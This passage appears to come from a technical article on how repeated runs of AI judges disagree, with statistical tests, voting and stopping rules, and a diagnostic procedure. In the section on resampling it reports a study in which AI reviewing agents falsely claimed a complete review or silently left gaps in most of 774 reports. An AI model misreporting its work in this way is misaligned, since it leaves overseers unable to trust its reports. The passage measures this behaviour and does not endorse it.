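A close comparison can easily change from win to tie. Suppose the verdict depends on a noisy estimate of the difference in quality, and the judge returns a tie when the estimate is near zero. An item near the boundary between win and tie might have probabilities of 0.6 for a win, 0.35 for a tie and 0.05 for a loss. Two runs would then give one win and one tie 42% of the time, but one win and one loss only 6% of the time.

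A reversal from win to loss therefore deserves more attention, provided the judge uses ties. If it almost never does, even a small change in how it assesses a close item will reverse the winner. In Yagubyan's experiment, "tie" was not GPT-4o-mini's most common verdict on any of the 29 questions. An evaluator who sees a reversal should first check the judge's tie rate, then whether the answers switched order between runs and whether the software assigned the labels correctly. If none of these explains the reversal, the written reasoning may show that the judge found an error in an answer in one run and missed it in another.

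Three verdicts on an item are unlikely to all differ if the judge has a strong usual verdict. If the usual verdict has probability 0.8 or more, this happens less than 5% of the time. When they do all differ, the question may be unclear, the answers may have different strengths that the instructions don't rank, or the judge may be guessing.

### Are the answers just close?

Yorke tested this explanation for GPT-4.1 by using a separate run to measure how strongly the judge preferred one answer, on a scale from 0 to 2. Outcomes changed between two other runs as follows:

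| Strength of preference in the separate run | Outcomes that changed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 5.5% |

Closeness in the judge's own verdicts therefore predicts instability well. But a strength of zero can also come from an order effect, since opposite preferences in the two orders cancel out. Yorke also cautions that the reruns don't show whether an item is ambiguous or the judge is unstable on it.

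A second judge can partly test whether ambiguous answers cause the divergent verdicts, because ambiguity should make different judges change their verdicts on the same items. In Yagubyan's results, each of the two judges had a flip rate above 20% on eight of the 29 questions, but only two of those questions were the same for both judges. Chance alone would produce an overlap of 8 × 8/29 = 2.2. The correlation between the two judges' flip rates was only 0.11, though with so few questions the true value could plausibly be from about −0.3 to 0.45. On one mathematics question, GPT-4o-mini chose B in 27 of 50 runs, while GPT-4.1-mini chose B in all 50. Yagubyan shuffled the answers, so GPT-4o-mini's split may reflect the answers' order, but it doesn't show that the question had no clear winner.

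Similar scores don't explain the splits well either. Yagubyan also had the judges score each answer separately 50 times. The average gap between the two answers' mean scores was only 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Many questions with small gaps had high flip rates, but 25 of the 58 flip rates were zero, so a judge can choose the same winner 50 times even though its scores for the two answers are usually close.

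Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice can turn a weak or nonexistent difference into an unstable verdict. That may be true of some questions, but the prompt allowed a tie, so the judges weren't forced to choose. A verdict that repeats 50 times also shows a consistent preference.

Separate scores may be too coarse to show that preference. The answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4, near the top of the scale, which leaves little room to distinguish them. The gaps are also larger than noise alone would produce. Scores for the same answer varied with a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the difference between two averages of 50 has a standard error of 0.6 × √(2/50) = 0.12. If the judge's scoring favored neither answer, the average gap would be about 0.10. Small score gaps are therefore weak evidence that a split is a toss-up.

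### What a majority vote can fix

Majority voting can reduce the effect of an occasional divergent verdict. Suppose the usual verdict has probability 0.8 and is correct, and there is one alternative. A three-run majority is right if all three runs return the usual verdict or exactly two do:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%.

The same calculation gives 94.2% for five runs and 96.7% for seven. But voting only makes the majority more likely to match the judge's usual verdict. If that verdict is wrong and the correct one has probability 0.2, the majority is right 10.4% of the time with three runs, 5.8% with five and 3.3% with seven.

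With a third outcome, the vote can end without a winner. Here the usual verdict again has probability 0.8, and the other two have 0.1 each:

| Runs | Usual verdict wins | No single winner | Another verdict wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 4.8% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| 7 | 97.7% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

With three runs, the usual verdict wins as often as before, but nearly half of the failures now end without a winner. With seven runs, it can also win with a plurality of only three votes if the other two verdicts get two each.

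Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, prove that merging different wrong answers into one never helps the right answer win a plurality vote. In their example, a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, a wrong one 60% of the time and no answer otherwise. With 16 calls per vote, the right answer wins 7.4% of the time if all the wrong answers are identical, but 88.7% of the time if they are spread evenly over 32 alternatives.

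Merging ties with losses can change the result of a vote over repeated verdicts. If an item has probabilities of 0.4 for a win by A and 0.3 each for a loss and a tie, a win gets the most votes over many runs. If the evaluator merges losses and ties before the vote, "A did not win" has probability 0.6 and gets the most votes instead.

An evaluator should decide in advance what to record when no verdict gets the most votes. Recording a tie is convenient, but it hides the difference between a judge that repeatedly rates the answers equal and one that returns two wins, two losses and a tie.

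Voting works best when the runs don't share a cause of error. On a word-sorting task, Li and Li shuffled the input separately for each call to a small Qwen model. The vote's accuracy rose by 21.1 points, while the accuracy of single calls hardly changed. Alternating the order of two answers could similarly keep a judge's preference for one position from biasing every vote in the same direction.

The benefit of adding votes can shrink quickly. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) suggests starting with three to five votes and checking whether more are worth the cost. In *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026), a judge assessed whether speech transcripts preserved the intended meaning. A three-round vote raised its correlation with human scores from 0.854 to 0.863, and five or seven rounds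 did no better overall.

### Why "11 runs" fits few items

Yagubyan estimated how many runs a vote needs by sampling verdicts from each question's 50 runs and checking how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single run matched 86.6% of the time. The table shows how many runs it took to reach 90% and 95%:

| Questions | 90% match | 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 runs | 11 runs |
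| 14 with a mean flip rate below 10% | 1 run | 3 runs |
| 15 with a mean flip rate of 10% or more | 15 runs | more than 50 runs |

According to the paper's abstract, unstable questions need 15 runs, compared with an average of 11, but the 15 runs are for only a 90% match and the 11 are for a 95% match. The average is also more than the stable questions need and far fewer than the unstable ones need.

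The number of runs needed to identify a judge's usual verdict on an item rises steeply as its verdicts approach an even split. With two possible verdicts, a majority vote needs 7 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the usual verdict if that verdict has probability 0.8, about 15 runs at 0.7 and about 65 at 0.6. At 0.54, the share in GPT-4o-mini's 27–23 split, it needs about 420.

For such items, the 50-run verdict is a poor reference. A verdict must appear in at least 33 of the 50 runs to rule out a coin flip between two verdicts at the usual 5% level. In 11 of the 58 combinations of judge and question, the most common verdict appeared fewer than 33 times. Yagubyan still calls verdicts that differ from the most common one "incorrect outcomes". The curve also comes from only two judges and from answers chosen to be close, so other judges and items could need very different numbers of runs.

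### Adding runs only where they help

The simplest way to save runs is to stop when the remaining ones can't change the winner. In a planned three-run vote, the third run is unnecessary if the first two match. If five runs are planned and there are two possible verdicts, the usual one with probability 0.8, stopping as soon as either has three votes takes 3.6 runs on average and gives the same winner as running all five. Li and Li saved 28% to 30% of calls this way with a maximum of 16.

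Another option is to keep running the judge until one verdict leads every other by a fixed number of votes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this method to choose each move in a puzzle. Let p be the probability that a single run gives the usual verdict. With two possible verdicts and a required lead of two, a pair of runs gives the usual verdict twice with probability p² and the alternative twice with probability (1 − p)². Otherwise the vote is level again and the process restarts. The usual verdict therefore wins with probability p²/[p² + (1 − p)²]. For a lead of k, the probability is 1/[1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k].

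| Probability of the usual verdict | Lead of 2: usual verdict wins | Average runs | Lead of 3: usual verdict wins | Average runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 98.8% | 2.4 | 99.9% | 3.7 |
| 0.8 | 94.1% | 2.9 | 98.5% | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 69.2% | 3.8 | 77.1% | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 4.0 | 50.0% | 9.0 |

At 0.8, a lead of two is almost as dependable as a fixed five-run vote but takes about three runs on average. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) proves that two is the smallest lead that any rule in a broad class can use. The idea is that if a single vote isn't enough to stop, a 2–1 split isn't either, because the lead is still one and there is more disagreement.

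The last row shows the main weakness of this method. A coin-flip item also reaches a lead of two, usually within a few runs, so a declared winner doesn't prove that the item is stable. The stopping rule in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) certifies the most probable answer with at most a 5% risk of error, but it needs at least 53 runs, even if they all match.

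A practical rule is to run every item twice and stop if the verdicts match. If they differ, the evaluator adds runs until one verdict leads by two, or by three for an important decision, up to a limit such as ten runs. Items that reach the limit remain unresolved. For the others, the evaluator records the vote count with the verdict, to distinguish a 4–2 result from a 2–0 result. For the earlier mix of 900 stable items and 100 coin flips, requiring a lead of two would take about 2,270 runs without a limit, while running every item five times would take 5,000.

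About 50 of the coin-flip items would still match on their first two runs and receive no more. The evaluator should therefore also rerun a random sample of the matching items to estimate how many are unstable. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) addresses the same problem for judges that give scores. Its method first runs every item equally often, then gives further runs to the items with the highest upper estimates of score variation, so an item that looks stable after a few runs can still receive more. The method reached the same worst-case error as the closest practical alternatives with about half as many calls.

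Any agreement figure should come from the first two runs of every item. The later runs cover only items whose first two verdicts differed, and they stop once one verdict is far enough ahead, so including them would distort the figure.

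## Is the disagreement in one run, in a few items, or everywhere?

Two evaluations can have identical agreement figures even though one contains a single bad run and the other is unstable throughout. Suppose a judge gives verdicts on 100 items in three runs. All three verdicts match on 58 items and split two against one on the other 42, so all-runs agreement is 58% and pairwise agreement is 58 + 42/3 = 72%. The two invented evaluations below both fit that description:

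| | Evaluation A | Evaluation B |
|---|---|---|
| Splits where run 1 is the odd one out | 2 | 14 |
| Splits where run 2 is the odd one out | 2 | 14 |
| Splits where run 3 is the odd one out | 38 | 14 |
| Runs 1 and 2 agree | 96% | 72% |
| Runs 1 and 3 agree | 60% | 72% |
| Runs 2 and 3 agree | 60% | 72% |
| Average over the three pairs | 72% | 72% |
| All-runs agreement | 58% | 58% |

Two runs agree on every unanimous item and on every split where only the third run differs. In evaluation A, runs 1 and 2 agree on 58 + 38 = 96 items. The judge gave almost identical verdicts in those two runs, and something changed in run 3. In evaluation B, no single run accounts for the disagreement, and replacing any of them with a new one would probably give about the same figures.

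If a report gives agreement for each pair of runs, readers can use subtraction to find how often each run is the odd one out. In evaluation A, run 3 is the odd one out on 96% − 58% = 38% of items.

### Testing whether one run stands apart

If all three runs took place under the same conditions, each is equally likely to be the odd one out on any split item. This is true even if some items are far less stable than others, because the run numbers are then only labels. With 42 splits, the expected count is 14 per run. The chi-squared test squares each run's distance from that count, divides by the expected count and adds the results. For evaluation A this gives

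(2 − 14)²/14 + (2 − 14)²/14 + (38 − 14)²/14 = 864/14 = 61.7.

For three runs, the probability of getting a value of x or more by luck is about e^(−x/2), which falls below 5% when x exceeds 5.99. A value of 61.7 is practically impossible by luck. Counts less uneven than those in evaluation A can also pass 5.99. For example, counts of 22, 11 and 9 give 7.0, which has a probability of 3%.

With few splits, it is better to count the possibilities exactly. The same run is the odd one out in all of three splits with probability 3 × (1/3)³ = 1/9, and in all of four with probability 1/27, or 3.7%. No run can stand out at the 5% level with fewer than four splits. Items on which all three verdicts differ have no odd one out, so they don't count as splits.

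For more than three runs, an evaluator can use a shuffle test. The evaluator counts how often each run departs from the item's most common verdict and notes the largest count. The evaluator then randomly shuffles each item's verdicts among the runs several thousand times and finds the largest count after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a count at least as large as the original, the run with the largest original count probably differs from the rest.

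With four or more runs, it is still worth checking the agreement of each pair. Runs 1 and 2 might match each other, and runs 3 and 4 might match each other, but agreement between the two groups might be low. In that case, something probably changed between runs 2 and 3, even though no single run differs from all the others.

The test also assumes that the splits are independent. If a server fault affected 38 consecutive items, the run did differ, but only during the fault. Listing the departures in the order the judge processed the items would show whether to redo the whole run or only part of it.

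### Did one judge stand apart in Lewis–Holyfield?

The same count can be used on human judges. On March 13, 1999, the heavyweight title fight between Lennox Lewis and Evander Holyfield ended in a draw, although many observers thought Lewis had clearly won. Most of the criticism fell on Eugenia Williams, the only judge who scored the fight for Holyfield. Each of the 12 rounds is an item here, and the three columns are different people rather than runs of one judge:

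| Round | Christodoulou | Williams | O'Connell | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lewis | Lewis | Lewis | |
| 2 | Lewis | Lewis | Lewis | |
| 3 | Holyfield | Holyfield | Holyfield | |
| 4 | Lewis | Holyfield | Lewis | Williams |
| 5 | Lewis | Holyfield | Lewis | Williams |
| 6 | Lewis | Lewis | Holyfield | O'Connell |
| 7 | Lewis | Lewis | even | O'Connell |
| 8 | Holyfield | Holyfield | Holyfield | |
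| 9 | Holyfield | Holyfield | Holyfield | |
| 10 | Holyfield | Holyfield | even | O'Connell |
| 11 | even | Holyfield | Holyfield | Christodoulou |
| 12 | Lewis | Lewis | Lewis | |
| Total | 116–113 Lewis | 115–113 Holyfield | 115–115 | |

Williams was the odd one out twice, O'Connell three times and Christodoulou once. Williams and Christodoulou agreed on nine rounds, more than any other two judges, although their totals favoured different fighters. If an even round counts as half a disagreement, Williams and O'Connell are equally far from their colleagues.

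Six splits can fall on three judges in 3⁶ = 729 ways, and only 90 of those are perfectly even, so 88% are at least as uneven as the real cards. But with only six splits, the test could hardly have detected a difference between the judges. Even if one judge had been the odd one out in five of the six, a result at least that uneven would have had a 5.3% probability by chance.

Williams and Christodoulou differed on three rounds, and Williams scored all three more favourably for Holyfield. If each difference were equally likely to favour either fighter, all three would favour the same one with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%, so the direction of the differences doesn't settle the question either.

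Three judges' cards can show which judge differed from the others, but not who was right, so *Did Lennox Lewis Beat Evander Holyfield?* (Algranati, Cork and Lee, 2000) compares the official cards with those of broadcasters and other sports media. It uses small-sample methods, including an exact test, because the usual tests need far more than 12 rounds. Outside evidence favoured Lewis. The Associated Press scored the fight 116–111 for him, and he landed 228 more punches than Holyfield, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Holyfield-Lewis Rematch*.

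Williams told a New York state Senate hearing that photographers had sometimes blocked the view. After watching a tape, Williams would have scored the fight a draw. The Los Angeles Times' *Lewis-Holyfield Judge Says View Was Obscured* pointed out that giving round 5 to Lewis would have made the card 114–114 and still left the fight a draw. There were rumours of a payoff, but nobody presented evidence of wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Double Jeopardy*.

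A different way of combining the same cards would have changed the result. Baumann and Singleton (2024), in *They were robbed!*, propose awarding each round to the boxer whom most judges favoured and then counting rounds. Lewis would have won 7–5 under that rule. In their simulation of evenly matched 12-round fights, each judge misreads 10% of rounds and one of the three judges favours a particular boxer. That boxer wins 46.9% of fights under the present rule and 24.3% under the proposed one.

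An evaluator with three runs can likewise total each run and see which model wins the most runs, or take the majority verdict on each item and total once. The second method limits the effect of one divergent run, because that run's verdict on an item counts only when another run agrees with it or the other two split.

### Is it a few items or all of them?

When no single run stands out from the others, the instability may be concentrated in a few items or spread across all of them. Evaluation B is consistent with both. As the earlier comparison of two judges showed, all-runs agreement levels off as runs are added if only some items are unstable, but keeps falling if all of them are.

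To check whether the disagreements are concentrated in some items, the evaluator finds the flip rate that would produce the observed pairwise agreement if all items were equally unstable, calculates the all-runs agreement that rate implies, and compares it with the observed all-runs agreement. A higher observed figure means that the disagreements are concentrated. With two outcomes, this check needs at least four runs, because with three runs pairwise agreement determines all-runs agreement.

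The eight classifications per report from Smyth and colleagues, described earlier, show this bunching. Overall, 97.7% of classifications matched the report's usual class. If every report had that same chance of a match each time, all eight classifications would agree on 0.977⁸ = 83.0% of the 774 reports, or about 642. They actually agreed on 705 (91.1%), about six standard deviations more.

The reports that split also had more minority classifications each than equal flip rates would produce. About 142 of the 6,192 classifications differed from their report's most common class. If every report had the same flip rate, these would be spread over about 132 reports, nearly all of them split seven to one. They fell on only 69 reports, or about two per report.

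In 43 of these 69 reports, the judge's verdicts varied between two classes: the agent had falsely claimed a complete review, or it had merely left the gap unmentioned. If only those two classes appeared on the 43 reports, merging them would raise all-runs agreement to 748/774, or 96.6%. Defining the boundary between them more clearly would probably improve this judge's consistency more than extra runs would.

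*SLR-Eval* passes the same check but is harder to interpret. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find and fix flaws in proposals for changes to software. Its judges decided whether each agent's answer met each of 1,726 criteria, giving 39,698 items with nine judgments apiece. Pairwise agreement on "satisfied" or "not satisfied" was 94.08%. If every item were equally unstable, the probability p of its usual verdict would solve

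p² + (1 − p)² = 0.9408,

which gives p = 0.969. All nine judgments would then match on 0.969⁹, or about 76%, of items. They actually matched on 85.8%. With "contradicted" as a third verdict, pairwise agreement of 92.28% implies about 69% unanimity, against 81.5% observed.

But the nine judgments came from three different models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with three trials each. Suppose each model always repeated its own verdicts, and one model disagreed with the other two on 11.8% of items. Those items would split six to three, so half of their pairs would disagree. Pairwise agreement would again be 94.08%, and all nine judgments would match on 88.2% of items. High unanimity could therefore come from three stable models that give different verdicts on some items.

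Comparing pairs of trials from the same model with pairs from different models can separate the two explanations. Nine judgments make 36 pairs, 9 within a model and 27 between models, and the published agreement figure of 94.08% pools them all. Since agreement within a model can't exceed 100%, agreement between models must average at least (36 × 94.08 − 9 × 100)/27 = 92.1%. If models agree with themselves at least as often as with each other, agreement between models is also at most 94.08%. Self-agreement could then be anywhere from 94% to 100%.

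No model seems to have been the odd one out much more often than the others. On a sample of 852 items, *SLR-Eval* reports agreement of 91.3% to 93.4% between the models' majority verdicts. By the subtraction used for evaluation A, the models' odd-one-out counts differed by at most 2.1% of the sample, or 18 items.

### Has a run shifted its outcome shares?

A run may differ from the others mainly in how often it uses an outcome, for instance by calling more ties. The direction of the disagreements can show this. In the same sample of 852 items, two people independently marked whether each answer met each criterion. The panel of nine AI judgments agreed with the second reviewer on 89.7% of items, but it marked 22.4% as satisfied, compared with the reviewer's 32.3%. The panel was stricter in 86 of their 88 disagreements and more generous in 2.

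If neither were stricter overall, the disagreements should go each way about equally often. McNemar's test squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their total, which gives (86 − 2)²/88 = 80.2. A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Criteria applied to the same answer aren't fully independent, so the test overstates the certainty, but a split of 86 to 2 still leaves little doubt that one is stricter overall.

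Bowker's test does the same for three outcomes, taking two at a time. Suppose that runs 1 and 3 in evaluation A differ on their 40 items like this:

| Change from run 1 to run 3 | Items | Opposite change | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| win to tie | 22 | tie to win | 2 |
| loss to tie | 12 | tie to loss | 2 |
| win to loss | 1 | loss to win | 1 |

Bowker's statistic is (22 − 2)²/24 + (12 − 2)²/14 + (1 − 1)²/2 = 23.8, far above the 5% limit of 7.81.

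The Stuart–Maxwell test looks only at whether the totals changed. Run 3 has 20 fewer wins, 10 fewer losses and 30 more ties than run 1. Call these changes W, L and T. Let a, b and c be half the number of items that moved in either direction between win and loss, win and tie, and loss and tie, so a = 1, b = 12 and c = 7. The statistic is

(cW² + bL² + aT²) / [2(ab + ac + bc)] = (2,800 + 1,200 + 900)/206 = 23.8,

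against a limit of 5.99. The two values happen to be almost equal here, but they can be far apart. If 12 items moved from win to loss, 12 from loss to tie and 12 from tie to win, with no moves the other way, the totals would stay the same. The Stuart–Maxwell statistic would be zero and Bowker's would be 36.

Both tests can miss a badly divergent run. Suppose the software reversed the order of the answers in one run and didn't change the labels back, so that wins and losses were swapped. If wins and losses were equally common, both statistics would be about zero, even though that run contradicted the others on every item without a tie. The odd-one-out count would reveal the disagreement.

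### Splitting the variation into item, run and remainder

Analysis of variance puts the sources of disagreement on one scale. Each win scores 1 and any other verdict scores 0. The variation in the 300 scores then splits into differences between items, differences between the runs' averages, and a remainder.

Suppose half of the verdicts in each run of evaluation B are wins. The squared distances of the scores from their mean add up to 75. Differences between item averages account for 47 of this and differences between run averages for none, which leaves a remainder of 28. Dividing by the degrees of freedom gives 47/99 = 0.475 for items and 28/198 = 0.141 for the remainder. Each item average includes some of the remaining variation, so the estimated item variance is (0.475 − 0.141)/3 = 0.111. Items account for 0.111/(0.111 + 0.141) = 44% of the variation.

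| | Item | Run | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation B | 44% | 0% | 56% |
| Evaluation A, if run 3 turned 38 wins into other verdicts | 47% | 18% | 35% |
| Evaluation A, if run 3 changed 19 verdicts each way | 44% | 0% | 56% |

The 44% is also Fleiss's kappa for evaluation B, (0.72 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5). This match is expected, because Scott's pi, Cohen's kappa and two related coefficients are intraclass correlations for different analysis-of-variance models, as well as chance-corrected measures of agreement (Blackman and Koval, 1993).

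The method's weakness, shown in the last row, is that the run share measures only whether a run's average moved. When run 3's changes cancel out, they all go into the remainder, and evaluation A looks exactly like evaluation B.

The remainder also mixes random changes with differences in how a run judges certain items. Separating the two requires repeated runs under each condition. A design like *SLR-Eval*'s, with three trials from each of three models, makes this possible because variation between trials of one model can't come from differences between models.

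### Finding the cause

When a run or group of runs diverges from the rest, the conditions of each run may explain why. The most useful comparison is between pairs of runs that share a condition and pairs that don't. For example, two runs on Monday and two on Thursday give two same-day pairs and four different-day pairs. If same-day pairs agree on 90% of items and different-day pairs on 80%, something associated with the date changed a further 10% of verdicts. If both agree on 80%, the date made no difference.

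Detecting an effect of answer order requires comparing each item's verdicts in the two orders, because a judge with a stable position bias gives the same verdict every time it sees an item in the same order. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models compare pairs of chatbot answers in both orders and combined each model's two verdicts into one. They ran this three times on about 500 pairs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same combined verdict all three times on every one of those pairs, but its verdict changed with the order on 14.2% of the full set of 4,000 pairs.

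A model's name may not identify the system that answered. Smyth and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a reviewing agent 50 times through each of two providers. The agent missed 61% of the planted defects through one provider and 42% through the other. The experiment tested agents rather than judges, but a judge's verdicts could shift in the same way if a service switched providers between runs. The log should therefore record the provider and the exact model version as well as the date.

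An evaluator who suspects that the prompt caused the disagreement should rerun the old wording alongside the new one. Yorke's reruns, described earlier, showed that ordinary variation can account for most of an apparent prompt effect.

Some divergent runs come from the software that reads the verdicts. In an early test, Han and Kim limited replies to 300 tokens, which cut some off. They raised the limit and repeated the test before collecting their main results. Missing verdicts can also affect judges unequally. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 76 of its 10,000 requests in the main study and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused 39, while the other three models refused none.

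If the evaluator saves every raw reply, they can check for errors in reading the verdicts by running the same extraction code on all the replies, without calling the judge again. If one run has reversed labels, swapping its wins and losses will sharply raise its agreement with the other runs.

### When does the disagreement change the result?

Random changes in verdicts largely cancel out over many items, but changes in one direction don't. Suppose two runs differ on a share f of n items, and each change is independent and equally likely to help or hurt a model. The difference between the model's scores in the two runs then has a standard deviation of √(f/n). If 20% of verdicts change, that is 6.3 percentage points for 50 items and 1.4 for 1,000. If all the changes go against the model, its score falls by 20 points however many items there are.

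The judge used by Smyth and colleagues is an example of instability that hardly matters. They repeatedly drew one of the eight classifications for each report and recalculated their main results:

| Share of the 774 reports | Original figure | Average after resampling | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading (false claim or unmentioned gap) | 80.4% | 81.1% | 80.5% to 81.7% |
| False claim of a complete review | 52.8% | 53.1% | 52.3% to 53.9% |
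| Unmentioned gap | 27.5% | 27.9% | 27.1% to 28.7% |
| Admitted gap | 19.6% | 18.9% | 18.3% to 19.5% |

No figure moved by as much as a point, because few reports were changeable. If 69 reports each left their usual class about a quarter of the time, the number in any one class would vary by about √(69 × 0.26 × 0.74) = 3.6 reports at most, or 0.5 points.

The original classifications look slightly unusual. Their 80.4% for misleading reports is just below the resampling interval, and their 19.6% for admitted gaps is just above the interval for that class. This is a single discrepancy, because the two percentages sum to 100. The original classifications differed from the most common class on 2.7% of reports, compared with 2.3% for a typical set. Even if the difference is real, it changes the main result by only 0.7 points.

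In *SLR-Eval*, averaging the nine judgments instead of taking their median also left the ranking of the 23 agents almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.997. This doesn't test whether the ranking would change if a different model made all nine judgments.

Scale AI, which helps businesses build and evaluate AI systems, reports larger shifts. It uses AI judges to compare two versions of an agent that differ in one respect, and found that metrics from the same test could change by 10–15% from one day to the next. A team could easily mistake a 5% improvement for a decline.

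Such a shift is stronger evidence of a change between days when there are more test cases. With 50 cases and 20% of verdicts changing at random, scores from two runs would differ by up to 12 points 95% of the time, even if the runs were a minute apart. With 1,000 cases, the same random changes would produce a difference of only up to about 3 points, so a shift of 10 would point to a change in the model or its servers. Repeating the test on the same day would show which explanation fits.

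To reduce the variance, Scale AI combined three judges whose prompts were worded differently but meant the same thing, which cut it by at least half. Averaging three independent results cuts variance by two thirds, so three runs of a single prompt might have done as well. Neither approach would help if a model update shifted all three results in the same direction.

The study by Han and Kim shows a case in which the choice of judge changed the conclusion. Their five judges compared answers from nine chatbots in 4,000 pairs on which people had already voted. The researchers then ranked the chatbots by each judge's verdicts and by the human votes. The measure of similarity was Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Nine chatbots make 36 pairings, so tau also gives the number that a judge ranked in the opposite order from people:

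| Judge | Same combined verdict in all three repeats | Kendall's tau with the human ranking | Pairings in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 0.889 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.2% | 0.889 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.8% | 0.667 | 6 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.5% | 0.667 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80.7% | 0.167 | 15 of 36 |

Instability doesn't explain the judges' differences from the human ranking, although the more repeatable judges were closer to it. People had a clear preference in 23 of the 33 pairings that the study tested directly. GPT-6 Luna reached a statistically clear conclusion in 14 of those, and 7 of the 14 contradicted the human preference. Random changes would pull a judge's win rates towards 50% and make clear conclusions rarer, so they wouldn't produce seven that contradict people's preferences. Luna also favoured Anthropic's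 chatbots by 0.245 points more than voters did, on a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0.

Collecting more verdicts from Luna didn't solve the problem. With up to 100 verdicts per pairing, it still failed to reproduce the human preference reliably in 16 of the 23 pairings. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reproduced it reliably in 22 pairings, with only 25 verdicts per pairing.

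Luna ran with reasoning turned off, so that setting, rather than the model, may explain the difference. The human votes measure preference, not correctness, so a judge that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong. Still, a developer who had used only one of these judges could not have known how much the ranking depended on the choice of judge, no matter how many times they repeated the run.

### A procedure for locating the disagreement

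1. Save the raw reply, answer order, date, provider, model version and prompt for every verdict. Extract all the verdicts again with the same code, and count the missing ones in each run.
2. Calculate the outcome shares of each run and the agreement of each pair of runs. Put the labels back in a common order first if the answers changed places.
3. Count how often each run is the odd one out, and test the counts against equal shares. With four or more runs, use the shuffle test and look for groups of runs that agree mainly among themselves.
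4. If a run stands apart, use Bowker's or the Stuart–Maxwell test to see whether it favours a particular outcome, then compare its conditions with those of the other runs. Repeat it under the original conditions. Discard it only for a documented fault, and report the result both with and without it.
5. If no run stands apart, compare all-runs agreement with the figure that equal flip rates would produce, using at least four runs of the same judge. If the real figure is clearly higher, read the items that split and look for a shared feature, such as an unclear boundary between two outcomes.
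6. Test suspected causes one at a time. Run the old and new conditions at least twice each, so that ordinary variation has its own measurement.
7. Recalculate the final score or ranking from each run separately, and again after drawing one verdict at random for each item. Then repeat the evaluation with a different judge, and check a sample against human labels if the two judges disagree about the result.
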